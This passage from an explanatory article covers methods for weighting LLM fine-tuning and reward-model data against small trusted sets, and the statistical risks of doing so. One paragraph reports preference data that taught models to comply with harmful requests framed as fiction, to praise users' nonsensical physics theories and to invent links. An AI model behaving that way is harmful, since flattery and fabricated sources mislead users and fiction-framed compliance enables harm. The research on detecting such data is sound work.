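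Ivanova and Ablin saw such a collapse in a test with 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of them mislabelled. The method found the correctly labelled images when the outer learning rate was between about 0.1 and 100 times the inner one. At much higher ratios, the weights concentrated on fewer images, in the extreme case on just one. A lower ratio is safer but slower, since training took about 1,000 times longer at 0.1 than at 100. Their proofs assume a loss with a single minimum, which language models do not have, but changing the weights slowly to prevent collapse is easy to try.

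Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Their alignment score also corrects the dot product for the curvature of the training loss. Developers can use influence scores to filter data. The LESS method, for example, can keep the top 5% of examples and drop the rest.

### Scoring examples with trusted ones in the prompt

Influence scores need gradients, which are expensive for large models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, avoided them with Bayes' rule. In an ideal Bayesian model, learning a candidate example raises the probability of the trusted answers by the same factor as learning the trusted answers raises the probability of the candidate. The second quantity is easier to estimate, because a language model can pick up patterns from examples in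 its prompt without any training. The score is

loss on the candidate alone − loss on the candidate after trusted examples.

The method puts the three trusted examples most similar to the candidate in the prompt and scores the candidate by how much they change the probability of its answer. If the probability is 2% without the trusted examples and 6% with them, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. By default, the method scores the training data once, before fine-tuning, which adds about 1.5% to the training time.

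The researchers fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One dataset, UltraFeedback, had 66,282 pairs of better and worse answers, and 5,147 pairs with high quality scores served as the trusted set. GPT-4o judged which model's answers were closer in meaning to the reference answers. The table gives the range of win rates across the four models. RHO-Loss is an older method that estimates the same score by training a separate model on the trusted set.

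| Training data | Win rate against no weighting | Win rate against RHO-Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 71–83% | 49–51% |
| Yahoo questions, sport as the target topic | 79–85% | 47–54% |
| UltraFeedback pairs | 61–65% | 47–52% |
| Reddit preference pairs, baking as the target topic | 70–80% | 48–57% |

Both the weighted and unweighted models also trained on the trusted examples. In the Yahoo test, these were the only sports examples in the training data, so much of the gain could have come from giving them more weight rather than from finding useful examples elsewhere. The researchers also ran a version that used the trusted set only for scoring.

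The method rescales the scores in each batch so that the lowest becomes a weight of 0 and the highest a weight of 1. Zhang, Yang and colleagues preferred this to exponential weights, which would exaggerate the differences. But a maximum weight of 1 doesn't limit one example's share of the total weight. If 63 scores in a batch are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and one is 20, the outlier gets a weight of 1 and the others get at most 0.05. The outlier then has 39% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 6 out of 64.

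In the main results, filtering to the top quarter of examples won 49% of comparisons against weighting, while filtering to the top half or the top tenth won about 40%. These results don't include effective sample sizes or a test of trimming the largest weights.

### Five weights for 50,000 samples

A reward model predicts how people would rate an answer, and developers use it to train other models, so errors in its data can spread. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, learned weights for the preference data behind a 12-billion-parameter reward model. They start from

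w⁰ = exp(u − γq),

where u is how much the model's predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off, q is how far the average prediction is from the human label, and γ balances the two. Examples that the model finds uncertain start with more weight, and those whose labels it strongly disputes start with less.

The outer level then minimises

trusted loss + β × Σ (w_i − w_i⁰)².

Like calibration, the penalty keeps weights close to their starting values. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each weight moves from its starting value by the rate at which increasing it lowers the trusted loss, divided by 2β. DORM sets no fixed upper limit on weights and relies on β to keep them from growing too large.

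With 50,000 training samples and 5,000 trusted ones, the model scored 90.5% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. A competing model trained on 585,000 samples scored 90.4%. In a comparison with 3,500 trusted samples, ordinary training scored 85.3%, the starting weights alone 86.4%, two-level learning alone 89.1%, and both together 90.2%. Increasing the trusted samples from 3,500 to 10,000 raised the score to 91.5%, as did adding 50,000 ordinary samples.

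The formulas give every sample its own weight, but the researchers assigned one weight to each dataset to save computation. The table shows how these weights changed during training.

| Dataset | Samples | Weight at the start | Weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 20,000 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Magpie | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| WildGuard | 5,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OpenAssistant2 | 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
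| OffsetBias | 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The paper reports neither an effective sample size nor a comparison with trimming, but these figures give an estimated final effective size of about 40,000 if each weight applies to every sample in its dataset, or about 36,000 if each weight is the dataset's share of the total. Either way, DORM's success is little evidence of how well 50,000 separate weights would work.

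Weighting whole domains became well known through DoReMi (2023). Xie and colleagues used a 280-million-parameter model to set weights for the 22 domains of The Pile, a large text collection, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with those weights. The larger model matched the accuracy of one trained with the default weights in 2.6 times fewer steps. DoReMi gives more weight to domains where the small model lags furthest behind a reference model. This is similar to the worst-group rule that Ramesh and colleagues applied to countries, and it uses no trusted set. However, in *Aioli* (2024), Chen and colleagues found that no existing method for learning such mixtures consistently beat sampling every domain equally.

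### Predicting what preference data will teach

A low loss on the trusted set doesn't reveal which traits the weighted data will strengthen. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (June 2026), by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, showed that developers can predict many of these changes before training. The study used Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2.

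Both answers in each pair were passed through the model, and a sparse autoencoder broke the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Concepts more active in the preferred answers were predicted to become more common after training. Across the whole dataset, these predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed. For changes tied to one kind of prompt, they explained 58%, partly because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

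Some of the lessons were clearly unintended. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request because the user had framed it as fiction. Training on the full dataset made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Other pairs taught a model to praise users for nonsensical physics theories and to give nonexistent links.

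The researchers tried several remedies, including filtering and subtracting a concept's score from the reward. Under the tilting formula, the subtraction is the same as giving a lower weight to answers that express the concept. Subtraction restored refusals of harmful requests most consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For four unwanted behaviours tied to particular prompts, however, only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Removing the examples of one odd genre of fan fiction did not stop the model from learning to write it, possibly because an earlier stage of training contained many more examples.

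Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* starts from a harmful behaviour instead and ranks the preference pairs by how much they contribute to it. The researchers then removed the top 30,000 pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and retrained the model. Removing a pair is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, and swapping goes further because it trains the model toward the opposite preference.

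A prediction about how a model's values will change can be correct but describe the change misleadingly. A project from MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, also predicted changes in a model's values from preference data alone, but most of the change came from the model refusing less often. *Where do LLM values come from* cites Goodfire's method as concurrent work on such predictions.

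Bhalla and colleagues guarded against chance patterns by splitting the data in half and keeping only effects with the same direction in both halves. This is a weak check by itself, since pure noise passes half the time. With 260,000 pairs, few large effects are likely to be noise, but noise is more likely to produce large effects in a trusted set of 100 examples.

### A hundred trusted answers

In calibration, the totals come from a census or a similar source and have little error. A trusted set serves the same purpose but is a small sample.

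Suppose a developer has 100,000 answers and wants the model to answer as a panel of experts would. Half of the answers are in the first person, and so are half of those the experts would write, so this trait needs no reweighting. The developer collects 100 expert answers. By chance, the first-person share of a sample this size is typically off by 5 percentage points. If 60 of the 100 are in the first person, a method that matches the trusted set gives first-person answers a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly then writes in the first person 60% of the time.

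Reweighting has replaced a correct figure based on 100,000 answers with a wrong one based on 100. Kish's formula does not show this error, because the effective share of the data is still 96%.

Learned weights are less reliable for rare subjects. Suppose 2% of the training data and 2% of the experts' answers are about shutting down an AI system, so the correct weight is again 1.

| Shutdown answers among the 100 trusted | Probability | Weight from matching |
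|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 27% | 1 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 9% | 2 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 2.5 or more |

In about one case in eight, exact matching would remove the subject of shutdown from training. With gradient-based methods, trusted answers on other subjects can still support answers about shutdown.

Chance gaps also add up across traits. Take k unrelated traits, each present in half of the data and half of the target, and match all of them to m trusted examples. Each gap multiplies the average squared weight by about 1 + 1/m, so

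effective share ≈ exp(−k/m).

| Irrelevant traits matched | 100 trusted examples | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 98% |
| 400 | 2% | 67% | 92% |

Learning weights for a few groups reduces the risk of overfitting the trusted set. DORM learns only five dataset weights from thousands of trusted samples, so chance has little effect on them. A method that learns a separate weight for every example can fit far more accidental patterns, much as survey weights become less stable when a survey splits respondents into tiny groups instead of pooling them.

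Weighting to a trusted set is still worthwhile when the data are further from the target than the trusted sample is likely to be. If only 20% of the 100,000 answers were in the first person and the target were 50%, weighting could cut the error from 30 points to 5. If the data are also typically off by only about 5 points, the smoothing formula for small survey groups would keep half of the observed gap, giving weights of 1.1 and 0.9.

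A larger trusted set reduces gaps that arise by chance, but not mistakes that its labellers share. If the experts tend to approve of long answers, the weights will favour length however many answers they check. Random labelling errors mostly weaken the signal. In a simple yes/no task where a wrong label reverses an example's gradient, the average trusted gradient would keep its direction and 80% of its strength if 10% of the labels were wrong. DORM beat ordinary training by 2.7 points when all 50,000 training labels were correct, and by 3.6 points when 10,000 were wrong. Its trusted labels were correct in both cases, so these results don't measure the effect of errors in the trusted set.

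### Fresh examples, limits and new estimates

Proponents of learned weights can reply that developers have ways to control this noise. The most useful is to learn the weights from one trusted set and check the model on another that played no part in training. If the loss falls on the first set but not on the second, the weights have probably fitted chance features of the first. DORM's model also trains directly on its trusted samples, so a separate set is essential.

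Fresh examples can improve the weights as well as test them. If the developer draws a new random set of 100 for each of ten estimates and averages the results, the typical error in the first-person share falls from 5 points to 1.6, whereas reusing the same 100 leaves it at 5. Errors that change with every batch largely cancel out, which may also explain why random weights did so little harm in the experiment by Ren and colleagues.

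Limits on the weights help when an estimate is badly wrong. With a minimum of 0.5 and a maximum of 2, a subject missing from the trusted set would keep half its weight, and one that happened to appear five times would get no more than double. But as with survey trimming, a subject that really needed a weight of 10 would stay far too rare.

Estimating the weights again during training accounts for changes in the model. In one run of the holdout-loss method with five rounds of scoring, the correlation between the first weights and later ones fell from 0.89 to about 0.7. The benefit of scoring again was small, as scoring five times instead of once won 52.8% of comparisons, and scoring nine times won 51.6%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues warn that a noisy or unrepresentative trusted set can make a model generalise poorly even when its results look good. Scoring again with the same trusted examples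 does not correct their errors, and new examples from the same few authors still have those authors' blind spots.
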